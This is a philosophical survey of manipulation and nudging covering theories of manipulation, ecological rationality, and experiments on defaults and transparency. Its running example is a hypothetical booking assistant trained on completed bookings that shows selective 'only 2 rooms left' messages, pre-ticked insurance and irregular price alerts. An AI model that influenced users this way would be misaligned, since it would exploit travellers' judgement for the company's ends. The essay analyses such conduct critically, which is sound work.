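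Nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone, so other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor has made it clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Most people who emphasise pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among several. If the assistant asked "are you sure?" four times after the traveller refused insurance, it would be applying pressure, and it would not need to exploit a bias to wear the traveller down.

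Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both tricks and pressure. He held that people manipulate others by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. If biases are weaknesses, this definition comes closest to the bias criterion. An assistant that learned that a traveller could not leave an alert unopened, and sent more alerts for that reason, would clearly be manipulating the traveller under this definition.

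Definitions that join several conditions with "or" leave it unclear what the different kinds of manipulation have in common. Klenk also raises a practical problem, partly in response to Kenton and colleagues, who define AI manipulation this way. Designers would have to say each time which kind they were trying to prevent, because a remedy for one may not help with another. For instance, a disclaimer might address hidden influence but not pressure.

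In his Mistake Account (2025), Noggle tries to find the common element. He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, a parent buys the phone to stop the nagging while still thinking it is a bad idea. Noggle counts akrasia as a mistake, along with false beliefs and unfitting emotions, and concludes that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The price alerts show why it helps to include akrasia. A traveller may know that most alerts are worthless, and so believe nothing false, yet keep checking the phone after deciding to stop.

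The Mistake Account comes closer to the bias criterion than most of its rivals, because exploiting a bias is a natural way to produce a mistake. On this account, exploiting a bias is manipulation if the influence works by producing a mistake. But manipulation doesn't require exploiting a bias, since people can induce mistakes in other ways, such as by lying.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through akrasia. In some cases it doesn't. The parent might have sensibly judged that peace in the house was worth the price of a phone, and it would still seem natural to say that the teenager manipulated them. The encyclopedia also raises doubt about whether the badness of mistakes can explain why people so often experience manipulation as a violation, since people don't usually feel violated by their own mistakes.

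### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk faults manipulators for choosing a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons to the other person. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can therefore be open or hidden, as long as it is careless in this sense. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares it with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether what they say is true, unlike a liar, who intends to communicate something false. Shakespeare's Iago plans carefully when he convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but he does not care whether Othello has any good reason to believe it.

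Manipulation of this sort can lead to true beliefs. If Othello's wife had been unfaithful, he would have been right about her but could still have complained about how Iago persuaded him. A traveller who hurries to book because of an accurate count of the rooms left could make a similar complaint.

Klenk (2024) suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system showed with what it would have shown if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An assistant with this aim might report that the hotel has two rooms left and that similar places nearby have plenty. If an assistant reports only the first fact, the omission is evidence that it was indifferent to the traveller's reasons. The test does not involve biases, which are irrelevant on this account except that people who care only about what works will often end up using them.

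The account may condemn too much. A health ministry that tests forty pictures on smokers and prints the one that makes the most people quit has also chosen a picture for its effect, although it could reply that it tested only pictures of real dangers. An assistant trained purely on completed bookings would count as manipulative even when it honestly described a room's faults, if honest descriptions led to more bookings. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI systems will count as manipulative, in which case the account would not help distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

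### No sharp boundary

Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies when enough features from a list are present, though no single feature is necessary. His list includes exploiting a person's psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, affecting the person in unwanted ways, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Exploiting a bias therefore counts towards manipulation but does not by itself make an influence manipulative. The ticked box exploits a vulnerability and has an unwanted effect on some travellers, but it is visible, and people who often book online may expect it. Cohen would probably consider it a borderline case.

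The metaphor of operating someone like a machine unites Cohen's cluster, so he accepts much of the picture behind the bias criterion. But in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) rejects the claim that treating people this way is necessarily disrespectful. A host who uses a little charm to settle a nervous guest's insecurities is working on the guest without argument, and calling that an insult would be strange. If he is right, showing that the ticked box operates the traveller like a machine would not settle whether it is wrong. The dispute is ongoing. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, the editors De Marco and Davies announced a direct exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with replies by other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

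Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is never wrong merely because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. On her view, the company's use of the box might be wrong because it took nine euros without proper consent. Her critics ask whether every wrongful case involves such a right. The accurate room count is a difficult case for her because it is hard to name a right that it infringes, unless travellers have a right to the information that the assistant left out.

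Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover all manipulation. His 2025 book offers two accounts, and the first aims only to capture an important set of cases. He has long held that manipulation does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, which makes it a matter of degree. He thinks we cannot understand manipulation without knowing how people depart from perfect rationality, but exploiting a bias is at most a typical sign of manipulation.

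One of Sunstein's test cases is a city that makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out to save money. This default relies on the same bias as the insurance box. If only one of them is manipulative, the difference must lie in something other than the bias, such as how clearly people can see the choice. That clarity also matters in deciding when a nudge is acceptable.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

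Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has some intention. Jongepier and Klenk explain why with an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron. It would sound odd to apologise for manipulating someone and add that you had not realised you were doing it. For Baron, it is enough that people aim to get someone to do something and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to neglectful relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. A booking assistant may lack even the motives that Joan has.

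Influence that nobody intended is already common online. Many companies run A/B tests, which show visitors different versions of a page and compare the results, and some tools install the winner automatically. Klenk (2024) notes that the winning version may contain a dark pattern. The person who ran the test may have wanted only more sales and never looked at how the page achieved them.

Accounts that define manipulation by the manipulator's state of mind have trouble with such cases. In his 1996 theory, Noggle judged a person's attitudes by the manipulator's standards. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits this approach with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality. But an assistant with no view about which emotions are fitting cannot try to produce unfitting ones. Renzo's account fails for a similar reason, because it requires someone who intends the traveller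 to fall short.

Hanna and Gorin also include intention in their definitions, but we could remove it and keep the rest, since a page can worsen deliberation or fail to track reasons without anyone planning it. The Mistake Account could include intention or leave it out, because influence can work by inducing mistakes whether or not anyone intends it to. Noggle's earlier version required an intention to induce a mistake, and Klenk objects that this would miss manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour.

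The hidden-influence view doesn't require intention, as long as the influence itself is what has to be hidden. Cohen's cluster account doesn't either, because intention is only one feature on its list. Klenk's account applies most directly to optimisers, since we can interpret carelessness in terms of function. On that reading, a "watch next video" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons for watching, whatever its designers intended.

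Even if manipulation doesn't require intention, not every harmful influence is manipulation. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022, edited by Jongepier and Klenk), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues imagine a superstitious woman named Jane who mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it doesn't manipulate her. The chapter therefore adds the condition that a feature manipulates someone only if it is there partly because it tends to have that kind of influence. The mud fails this test because its effect on Jane played no part in putting it there.

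The condition suits optimisers because it can be applied without deciding whether they have intentions. Suppose a simple website prints the number of free rooms beside every hotel, whether the number is 2 or 140. A low number may hurry some travellers, but it isn't there for that purpose. If an AI assistant shows low numbers because they raised bookings in earlier trials, the same words meet the condition and may be manipulative. Pepp and colleagues regard this as an advantage for regulators, who could judge a machine by its influence and why it has that influence, without making risky guesses about states of mind.

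People who think manipulation always requires intention can also say that machines manipulate only in a loose sense, much as a crime scene "suggests" a burglary. Or they can blame the company. The encyclopedia describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people. A firm that rewards its assistant for bookings and never checks how it gets them seems open to that criticism, even if no one there intended to exploit anybody.

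The condition proposed by Pepp and colleagues is necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. A clear map of Lisbon may also be on the site because it helps to sell rooms, but nobody would call it manipulative. To distinguish the map from the room count, they suggest combining their condition with an account of the influence itself. One candidate is Anne Barnhill's view that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their interest.

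The claim that an influence exploits a bias matters more when the manipulator is an optimiser than when it is human. We can criticise a human manipulator for malice or indifference, but with an optimiser we may have little to examine except why a cue is there and what it does to people's judgement. We would then have to show that the cue makes their judgement worse. That is not obvious for a count of the rooms left, because a traveller who hurries when few remain may be following a rule that usually works.

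## Heuristics that work: the objection from ecological rationality

If the traveller who hurries is following a rule that usually works, the "bias" that the room count relies on may not be an error. In that case, showing that an influence exploits it would not explain why the influence is wrong.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has pressed this objection against research on cognitive biases for decades. He uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people use it. *The rationality wars* describes the research programme, which models the heuristics people use and identifies the environments where those heuristics succeed.

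### Simple rules that beat complicated ones

If you are asked which of two cities has more people and have heard of only one, the recognition heuristic is to choose that one. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. San Diego was larger at the time, but more than a third of the American students chose San Antonio. All the German students chose San Diego, although they knew less about the United States and many had never heard of San Antonio.

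Recognising fewer cities can help someone judge which of two is larger. Suppose that when people recognise only one city of a pair, that city is the larger 80 per cent of the time, and that when they recognise both, they pick the larger 60 per cent of the time. Someone who recognises all of 100 cities will score 60 per cent. For someone who recognises 50 of them, about half the pairs contain one familiar city, a quarter contain two, and a quarter contain none, so that they have to guess. If this person picks the familiar city whenever there is only one, they score about 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 50, or 68 per cent.

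The heuristic works because people hear more about large cities than small ones, and it fails when they don't. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego in population, so the German students' answer would now be wrong. Companies can also buy recognition through advertising, so a familiar hotel chain may be no better than an unfamiliar one.

Equal division is another rule that does better than it looks. Many people saving for retirement split their money evenly among the funds on offer, which behavioural economists have treated as a naive mistake. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 models for choosing a mixture, and none consistently beat it across seven sets of financial data. They estimated that the standard method of optimising a portfolio of 25 assets would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division. Mark Kritzman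 and colleagues replied in 2010 that the optimised portfolios had done badly because they relied on a few years of past returns, and that optimisation won when given more sensible estimates.

The explanation is the bias-variance trade-off. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, leaving aside noise that no method can remove. Bias here is how far the estimate is from the truth on average, and variance is how much it varies from one sample to another. Suppose guests' scores for a hotel average 8 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3. A traveller who averages three random reviews has no bias but a variance of 3² ÷ 3 = 3, so the expected squared error is 3. Another traveller ignores the reviews and assumes that every hotel deserves a 7. This estimate has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its squared error is 1. With thirty reviews, the variance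 of the average falls to 0.3, and averaging them becomes the better method.

Ignoring information is therefore not always an error, even when it makes someone's judgements systematically wrong, but this does not show that any particular shortcut is good. The equal-division rule also lets whoever chooses the list of funds steer people who follow it, because they will hold more shares if the list includes more share funds.

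### The bias bias

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, accuses researchers of seeing systematic biases where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. For example, most people think coin flips are more likely to produce heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. Textbooks call this a fallacy because any three flips are equally likely to produce either. But in four flips, 4 of the 16 possible sequences contain heads-heads-tails and only 3 contain heads-heads-heads. People usually see more than three flips, so their intuition is right for the situations they usually encounter.

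Researchers can also create a bias by choosing unusual questions. When asked whether New York or Rome is further south, many people confidently say Rome, because it is warmer. Temperature is a good guide to latitude, but New York is an exception. Studies that chose questions with surprising answers found that people were overconfident. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 130 studies in which this overconfidence practically disappeared when the questions were a representative sample.

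He also disputes that biases do much damage. Hal Arkes and colleagues reviewed over 1,000 studies in which people reversed their preferences, and hundreds on the effects of wording. They found little or no evidence that such inconsistency made anyone poorer, less healthy or less happy.

Gigerenzer grants that a lack of evidence that biases harm people doesn't show that they are harmless. Most of the studies took place in laboratories where nobody was trying to profit from the participants. The experiments on dark patterns, which imitated a company that was, are more relevant to a booking site and did find large effects. Keith Stanovich and Richard West also point out that on many classic reasoning problems, people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability are more likely to give the textbook answer, which would be odd if the textbook applied the wrong standard. And some biases are errors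 even by Gigerenzer's account, such as thinking that tails is more likely on the next coin flip because the last three were heads.

### When thinking costs more than it is worth

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend heuristics on other grounds. Their theory of resource rationality, which they set out in 2020, holds that people should use whichever way of thinking gives the greatest expected benefit, after allowing for the time and effort it takes. A person who follows this rule will still make systematic mistakes, because removing them would take more effort than it is worth. Gigerenzer distrusts this kind of theory because it keeps optimisation as the ideal and only adds constraints. Critics also complain that a theorist can make almost any behaviour count as rational by assuming that thinking takes enough effort.

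For the ticked insurance box, though, the costs are easy to estimate. Suppose reading the terms would take ten minutes, which the traveller values at 5 euros, and there is a 30 per cent chance of discovering that the 9-euro policy is worthless to them. Reading saves 0.3 × 9 = 2.70 euros on average, so it makes sense to leave the box ticked. If the policy is worthless to 90 per cent of customers, the average saving is 8.10 euros, and a traveller who knew this would read the terms.

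The company can prevent even this by making the terms longer. If reading them takes 25 minutes, the cost rises to 12.50 euros, more than the price of the policy. No traveller should then read them, however bad the insurance is. Ignoring the terms is no mistake by the standard of resource rationality, so the bias criterion would miss this case, even though the company is profiting from travellers' limited attention.

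### The information in defaults, frames and low stock

Each lever in the booking example can work partly by conveying information, and defaults are the clearest case. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein's *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, which indicated that default effects arise partly because the choice of default reveals the policymaker's attitude. Gigerenzer points out that the default in a well-known organ-donation experiment had a large effect even though participants could change it with a single mouse click, which makes laziness a poor explanation.

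What should be done about a default depends on why people keep it. Goldin and Reck (2020) studied a planner who sees that people keep a default but does not know whether this reflects a real preference or a mistake. The planner should tend to choose a default that few people will need to leave if it reflects a preference, and to get people to make an active choice if it is a mistake. We cannot tell which case applies from the sales figures for a pre-ticked box.

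Frames can carry information too. The standard argument that framing effects are irrational assumes that two logically equivalent descriptions give the listener the same information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this is true only if the listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Usually the listener can infer something relevant. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one and then had to pick out the "half empty" glass. Most picked the one that had been full.

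The same reasoning applies to a patient who hears that 90 per cent of people are alive five years after an operation. Gigerenzer reports experiments in which 80 to 94 per cent of speakers chose the survival frame when fewer patients would have survived without surgery. A patient who feels encouraged by that frame may therefore be picking up the doctor's view that the operation helps. Sher and McKenzie's entry *Framing Effects* leaves open whether this explanation also holds for choices between gambles.

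Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether skill at inferring unstated meaning explains a framing effect. In their first experiment, 597 people read a report that girls and boys had done equally well at maths. Some versions stated that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and others reversed the order. When asked which group was naturally better at maths, most participants chose the one the wording had treated as the standard. These participants averaged 80 per cent on a separate test of spotting such implications, while the rest averaged 70 per cent. A second experiment found the same pattern.

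So understanding language well made people more susceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the view that framing effects come from careless thinking. But the inference also led many people to a conclusion for which the report gave no evidence. However intelligent the inference, it is mistaken if the writer chose the wording for some other reason.

Low stock can be evidence of quality, since other guests may have had good reasons for their choice. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that reasonable people might follow others' choices even against their own information. He imagined 100 diners choosing between two restaurants, where everyone starts out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private information in favour of B, and one has equally good information in favour of A. If that one chooses first and goes to A, the second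 diner's own information cancels out what the first diner's choice revealed, so the second diner also chooses A because of its small initial advantage. Everyone else ends up there as well, and although each diner has reasoned correctly, A is probably the worse restaurant.

### Do nudges give people reasons?

Philosophers have used this research to answer the charge that nudges bypass reason. Neil Levy, in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to psychological mechanisms that exist to respond to them. He compares a default with advice, arguing that it is rational to rely on what other people tell us and equally rational to rely on a recommendation they make by arranging the options.

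One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 per cent of the doctors ordered one. Other doctors were told that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that it had not yet taken place, and only 29 per cent cancelled it. The researchers thought this difference was irrational because both groups were given the same symptoms. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about what the patient needs.

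Andreas Schmidt's account, also from 2019, is closer to Gigerenzer's. It holds that a person's way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably achieves their ends in the type of environment they are in. A nudge can therefore make someone more rational by improving the environment. If a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, the habit of taking whatever is most noticeable becomes more useful to customers who want to live longer.

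Douglas argues in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that these defences prove too much. He imagines a prison where staff spray a thirst-inducing hormone into the air so that dehydrated prisoners will drink more water. Thirst is a reliable guide to what the body needs, and the spray makes it serve the prisoners' ends better, so Schmidt's argument would seem to imply that the spray neither exploits irrationality nor makes anyone less rational. Yet few people would say the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents.

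Douglas also doubts that people recognise the recommendations Levy describes. He imagines someone who, whenever they find a receipt on the pavement, assumes that a stranger dropped it to recommend the shop. Occasionally a stranger has, but the finder still hasn't recognised a recommendation, because they would have assumed the same about any receipt. Cafeteria customers may be in the same position. In an experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, a change in food placement worked equally well whether or not customers learned its purpose. If customers had been treating the placement as advice, we might expect it to work better once they knew that someone meant it as advice.

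Default effects fit Levy's account better than food placement does, since there is some evidence that people rely less on a default when they distrust whoever set it. A company could run a similar test on room counts by explaining to half its customers how the message works. If those customers hurried as much as the rest even after learning that the message meant little, their response would hardly count as a heuristic.

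Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them. But Parmer warns that designers can use people's ability to guide themselves to lead them towards the designers' own ends.

### Emptying the cue

A heuristic can be only as reliable as the cue it uses. Suppose 30 per cent of Lisbon's hotels are nearly full on the traveller's weekend, and a booking site shows "only 2 rooms left" beside 60 per cent of the nearly full hotels and 10 per cent of the rest. The message can be true beside a half-empty hotel, because it may refer to one type of room or to the rooms available through that site.

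Out of 100 hotels, 30 are nearly full, and 18 of those have the message. Of the other 70, 7 have it. So 18 of the 25 hotels with the message are nearly full, and a traveller who sees it should raise their estimate of the chance that the hotel is nearly full from 30 to 72 per cent. The problem is much easier to solve by counting hotels than by working with percentages. Gigerenzer reports that a two-hour course in this method raised students' correct answers to such problems from 10 to 90 per cent, and that the improvement lasted at least three months.

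In general, if b is the share of hotels that are nearly full, h the share of those hotels that carry the message, and f the share of the other hotels that carry it, the chance that a hotel with the message is nearly full is bh ÷ (bh + (1 − b)f). Suppose an optimiser puts the message beside every hotel because it raises bookings wherever it appears. Then h and f are both 1, and the formula reduces to b, so a traveller who sees the message should still put the chance at 30 per cent. The site could do this without making any false statements by taking rooms from each hotel two at a time.

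This changes whether hurrying is sensible. Suppose that waiting costs the traveller 40 euros if the hotel is nearly full, and that hurrying costs 20 euros if it is not, because they miss a cheaper room elsewhere. If the chance that the hotel is nearly full is 72 per cent, waiting costs 28.80 euros on average and hurrying costs 5.60. At 30 per cent, waiting costs 12 euros and hurrying costs 14, so waiting is slightly better. A traveller who has learned to trust the message will hurry anyway. The site's use of the message has turned a good rule into a bad one, but a psychologist who studied only this site might conclude that travellers have a scarcity bias.

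Travellers may eventually notice and stop trusting such messages. They would then ignore honest room counts too, and other sites would lose a useful way to inform their customers.

### A revised criterion

The calculation suggests instead that influence through a heuristic is illegitimate when, and because, whoever is responsible for it has corrupted the cue or moved the heuristic into an environment it does not fit. Someone corrupts a cue by using it in a way that makes it a less reliable sign of what people reasonably take it to indicate. This resembles giving false advice, and it can be wrong even if no one shows that the victim was irrational. Levy's position leads to a similar view, because he thinks that bad defaults undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons.

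The revised criterion makes the question about the insurance box empirical. The company could show a sample of travellers the terms and ask whether they want the policy. If most say yes, the ticked box means roughly what people take it to mean. If one in ten says yes and the company ticks the box because it earns a commission, the box is no longer useful as advice. A similar check would apply to a clinic's chatbot that described every operation by its survival rate because patients then agreed more often. Its wording would no longer indicate whether surgery helps. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) recommend helping people to decide rationally over the usual practice of redirecting their apparent biases towards good outcomes. Keeping cues informative would be one way to help.

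The revised criterion handles some cases less well than the original, because some biases are real. Many casinos display the recent results of a roulette wheel, and some gamblers bet on black after a run of reds. The display is accurate, and the casino has not corrupted anything, since past spins never predicted the next one. The original criterion explains what is wrong with encouraging these gamblers, but the revised one does so only if we stretch "an environment it does not fit" to cover any place where people make mistakes. It therefore seems better to keep the original criterion and add the revised one to it.

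True messages that a system shows selectively are a harder test. Suppose 40 of Lisbon's 50 listed hotels are nearly full on a busy weekend and only 5 on a quiet one, and the traveller thinks the two equally likely. If the assistant lists hotels in random order and shows how many rooms each has left, a low count beside the first hotel should raise the traveller's estimate that the city is busy from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. If the assistant always puts a nearly full hotel first, the traveller will see a low count on either kind of weekend, and the chance that the city is busy stays at 50 per cent. Every count is accurate, but the ordering means that a low count beside the first hotel is no longer evidence that the city is busy.

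That verdict depends on what travellers take the count to mean. Someone who reads it only as a fact about one hotel has lost nothing. The revised criterion also permits an assistant to show accurate counts only to anxious travellers, as long as the counts are as reliable for them as for anybody else. Many people would object to this targeting, and Parmer's worry about designers' ends explains their objection better than cue validity does.

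Variable rewards cause the most trouble, because the price alerts need not mislead anyone. The traveller may know that one alert in five contains a bargain, and it can still be reasonable to keep checking after several duds. If every alert had contained a bargain, a single dud would be strong evidence that the bargains had stopped. When only one in five does, five duds in a row will occur about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) even if nothing has changed, so it makes sense to keep looking for a while. An animal searching for scattered food would do well to persist in the same way.

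The company may have moved a foraging habit into an environment it does not fit, since nobody times the ripening of berries to keep an animal searching. To decide whether the habit fits, we would have to judge whether the bargains are worth the time the traveller spends checking, and a test of method was supposed to avoid judging outcomes. We can partly avoid this problem by comparing the alerts with a single message every evening that lists the same bargains. If the company has tried both and keeps the irregular alerts only because they produce more visits, that is evidence that it is using the traveller's persistence for its own ends, even though it has not corrupted any cue.

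## What separates a nudge from manipulation

A pre-ticked insurance box and automatic pension enrolment both rely on the default effect, but many people who would object to the box see nothing wrong with the pension plan. If both judgements are right, whether an influence is acceptable cannot depend only on the bias it uses. Defenders of nudges have offered three other tests: whether some influence was unavoidable, whether people can see the influence, and whether they can easily refuse it.

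### Some option has to come first

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein called anyone who arranges the setting of a decision a "choice architect", and argued that no arrangement is neutral. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a list of hotels has to put one first. They concluded that opposing nudges altogether makes no sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an analogy in response. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) make the same point in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* by observing that everyone dies eventually, but this doesn't justify killing anyone.

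The analogy shows that inevitability is no excuse, but it doesn't show that deliberate arrangement is wrong. A passenger who has to lean on somebody and picks the sturdy man over the frail one is also acting deliberately, and nobody would complain. A cafeteria manager who knows that the position of food affects what people choose can't escape responsibility by placing it at random, because that is also a decision.

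The argument that influencing people's choices is inevitable also applies to fewer cases than its defenders suggest. A list of hotels has to put one first, but the travel company doesn't have to set a default for insurance. It could make travellers answer yes or no before paying, just as participants in the third group of the organ-donation experiment had to choose without a default.

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that what matters is whether someone else is shaping our choices. On their account, nudges work by using flaws in people's decision-making, so a person nudged this way acts partly on the choice architect's tactics and not only on their own view of the options. Chance arrangements can produce the same choice without giving anyone else control over it.

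Martin Wilkinson also made intention central in 2013. He built on Raz's idea that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions, and held that a nudge manipulates only if the nudger intends this. An optimiser's choices are neither clearly accidental nor clearly intended. It may list a hotel first because doing so raised bookings, although nobody planned that ranking.

### Whether people can see the influence

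Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, compares nudges with subliminal images. Suppose a government wants to reduce obesity and splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice. Announcing that it uses such images would provide what Bovens calls type interference transparency, but viewers still could not tell when an image was affecting them. That would require token interference transparency, the ability to recognise each use. A cafeteria that puts its salads first meets this standard, because customers can see how the food is arranged.

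Bovens thinks such techniques "work best in the dark", so he does not ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining the arrangement. He requires only that a watchful person could work out the intention and raise the alarm. The insurance box passes this test easily, and so would many dark patterns. The test protects the public against secret abuses of power, but it does little for the traveller who wasn't watchful.

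De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, separate facts about the environment (the box is ticked), its effect (a tick makes people more likely to buy), and the nudger (someone ticked it for that reason). The traveller learns only the first of these from a glance at the page. Writers also disagree about what transparency requires. Thaler and Sunstein adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government must be able and willing to defend its policy in public. Hausman and Welch want the government to actually inform people, even if the nudge then works less well.

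Hansen and Jespersen's standard is stricter than Bovens's. For them a nudge is transparent only if we can reasonably expect the people it affects to work out both the intention and the means. They combine this with a distinction between nudges that engage reflection and nudges that act only on automatic behaviour, which gives four kinds:

| | People can work out the intention and means | People cannot |
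|---|---|---|
| **Engages reflection** | "Look right" painted on London streets | Describing an operation by whichever risk figure favours it |
| **Acts on automatic behaviour** | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out |

They regard both kinds in the right-hand column as manipulation, of choice in the upper row and of behaviour in the lower. They put subtle hints of scarcity, such as a queue outside a shop, in the upper right. The room count probably belongs there too, since everyone can read it but few will work out why the assistant is showing it.

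Hansen and Jespersen classify some defaults as transparent and others as non-transparent. They count a printer that defaults to double-sided printing as transparent, because people are bound to notice the result, but an opt-out donor register as non-transparent. The insurance box is hard to place. Its cost appears in the total, so an attentive traveller will notice it before paying, but someone who first notices the nine euros on a bank statement a week later has learned of it too late.

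They also dispute that nudges must be hidden to work. A sticker beside a light switch works because people notice it. They suggest that transparency may filter out only the changes in behaviour that people don't support.

### Telling people about the default

Several experiments have tested whether a default still works once people know about it. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording which treatments a person would want when too ill to say. The form came with answers already selected for five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The preselected answers were randomly set to favour either prolonging life or relieving discomfort. Half the participants learned about the defaults before they started, and the rest only afterwards.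 Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing selected.

Among people who had no warning, 46.9 per cent of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 per cent when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among those who were warned, the figures were 50.7 and 41.2 per cent, a gap of about 10 points. When the unwarned group learned about the defaults and chose again on a blank form, a gap of 11 points remained.

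Loewenstein and colleagues correctly conclude that defaults survive disclosure, but the warning also seems to have removed about two fifths of the effect. Most of the change came from people whose default was to prolong life. The share of their answers favouring comfort rose by 11 points, compared with 4 points in the other group. More than three quarters of participants had named comfort as their overall goal, so the warning helped most where the default conflicted with what people generally wanted. This is roughly the filter that Hansen and Jespersen predicted. Warned participants were also less likely to leave the decision to somebody else, which suggests that the warning prompted some of them to think.

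The warning mentioned that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to read theirs as advice. The 10-point effect that remained is therefore harder to defend as a sensible inference than most default effects. Effort might explain it, because changing an answer meant ticking another option and initialling it. Effort can't easily explain the gap on the blank form, though people may have wanted to be consistent. The participants were well educated and the decisions were hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to a checkout page.

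In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros each and asked how much of it they would contribute to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission licences. One group started from an empty box and the others from a default of 8 euros. In the default groups, some participants read that the default might influence their decision, some that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, and some read both.

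The researchers expected the warning about influence to provoke reactance and lower contributions. They found no sign of reactance, and contributions did not differ significantly between the groups with a default. Participants who knew the default's purpose still contributed more than the control group, but the evidence was inconclusive for those who read only about its influence. With only about 40 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate weakening of the default's effect.

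Disclosure can even strengthen a default. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports three experiments in which fewer people opted out when the recommender was open about the default from the start. People who got no explanation tended to find the recommender less sincere and to feel deceived. *Transparent by choice* extends this work to online defaults, such as those for cookies and purchases, and also finds that volunteering the information increases compliance.

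These results cast doubt on whether a notice under the insurance box would protect travellers. If openness makes a company seem sincere, an optimiser that tests different notices may keep the one that sells the most insurance. A "Sponsored" label likewise did little to protect people from a chatbot's persuasion. Transparency may still matter because people are entitled to know what others are doing to them, even if knowing doesn't free them from the influence.

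### Whether people can refuse

Defenders of nudges often point out that people remain free to choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen reply that this freedom exists in principle but may not in practice, since the case for nudging is that people often fail to act on their considered preferences.

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that a nudge must leave people's options intact and be easy to resist, meaning that someone who did not want to go along with it could effortlessly refuse. They must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it triggers, without either ability being seriously weakened by, for example, time pressure, fatigue, stress or distraction. If an influence uses the same means but is hard to resist, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod". His test therefore depends on how much control the influence exerts, whichever technique it uses.

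The booking assistant's cues therefore have to be judged together. A rested traveller with an afternoon to spare can easily untick a pre-ticked box. If the assistant also displays "only 2 rooms left", it creates time pressure that makes the box harder to untick.

Saghai's definition also excludes influences that create a preference where a person had none. Someone indifferent to an option can't want to refuse it, so the question of whether they could easily refuse doesn't arise. Saghai says such influences may still be permissible. This matters for insurance because many travellers will never have thought about it before they see the box.

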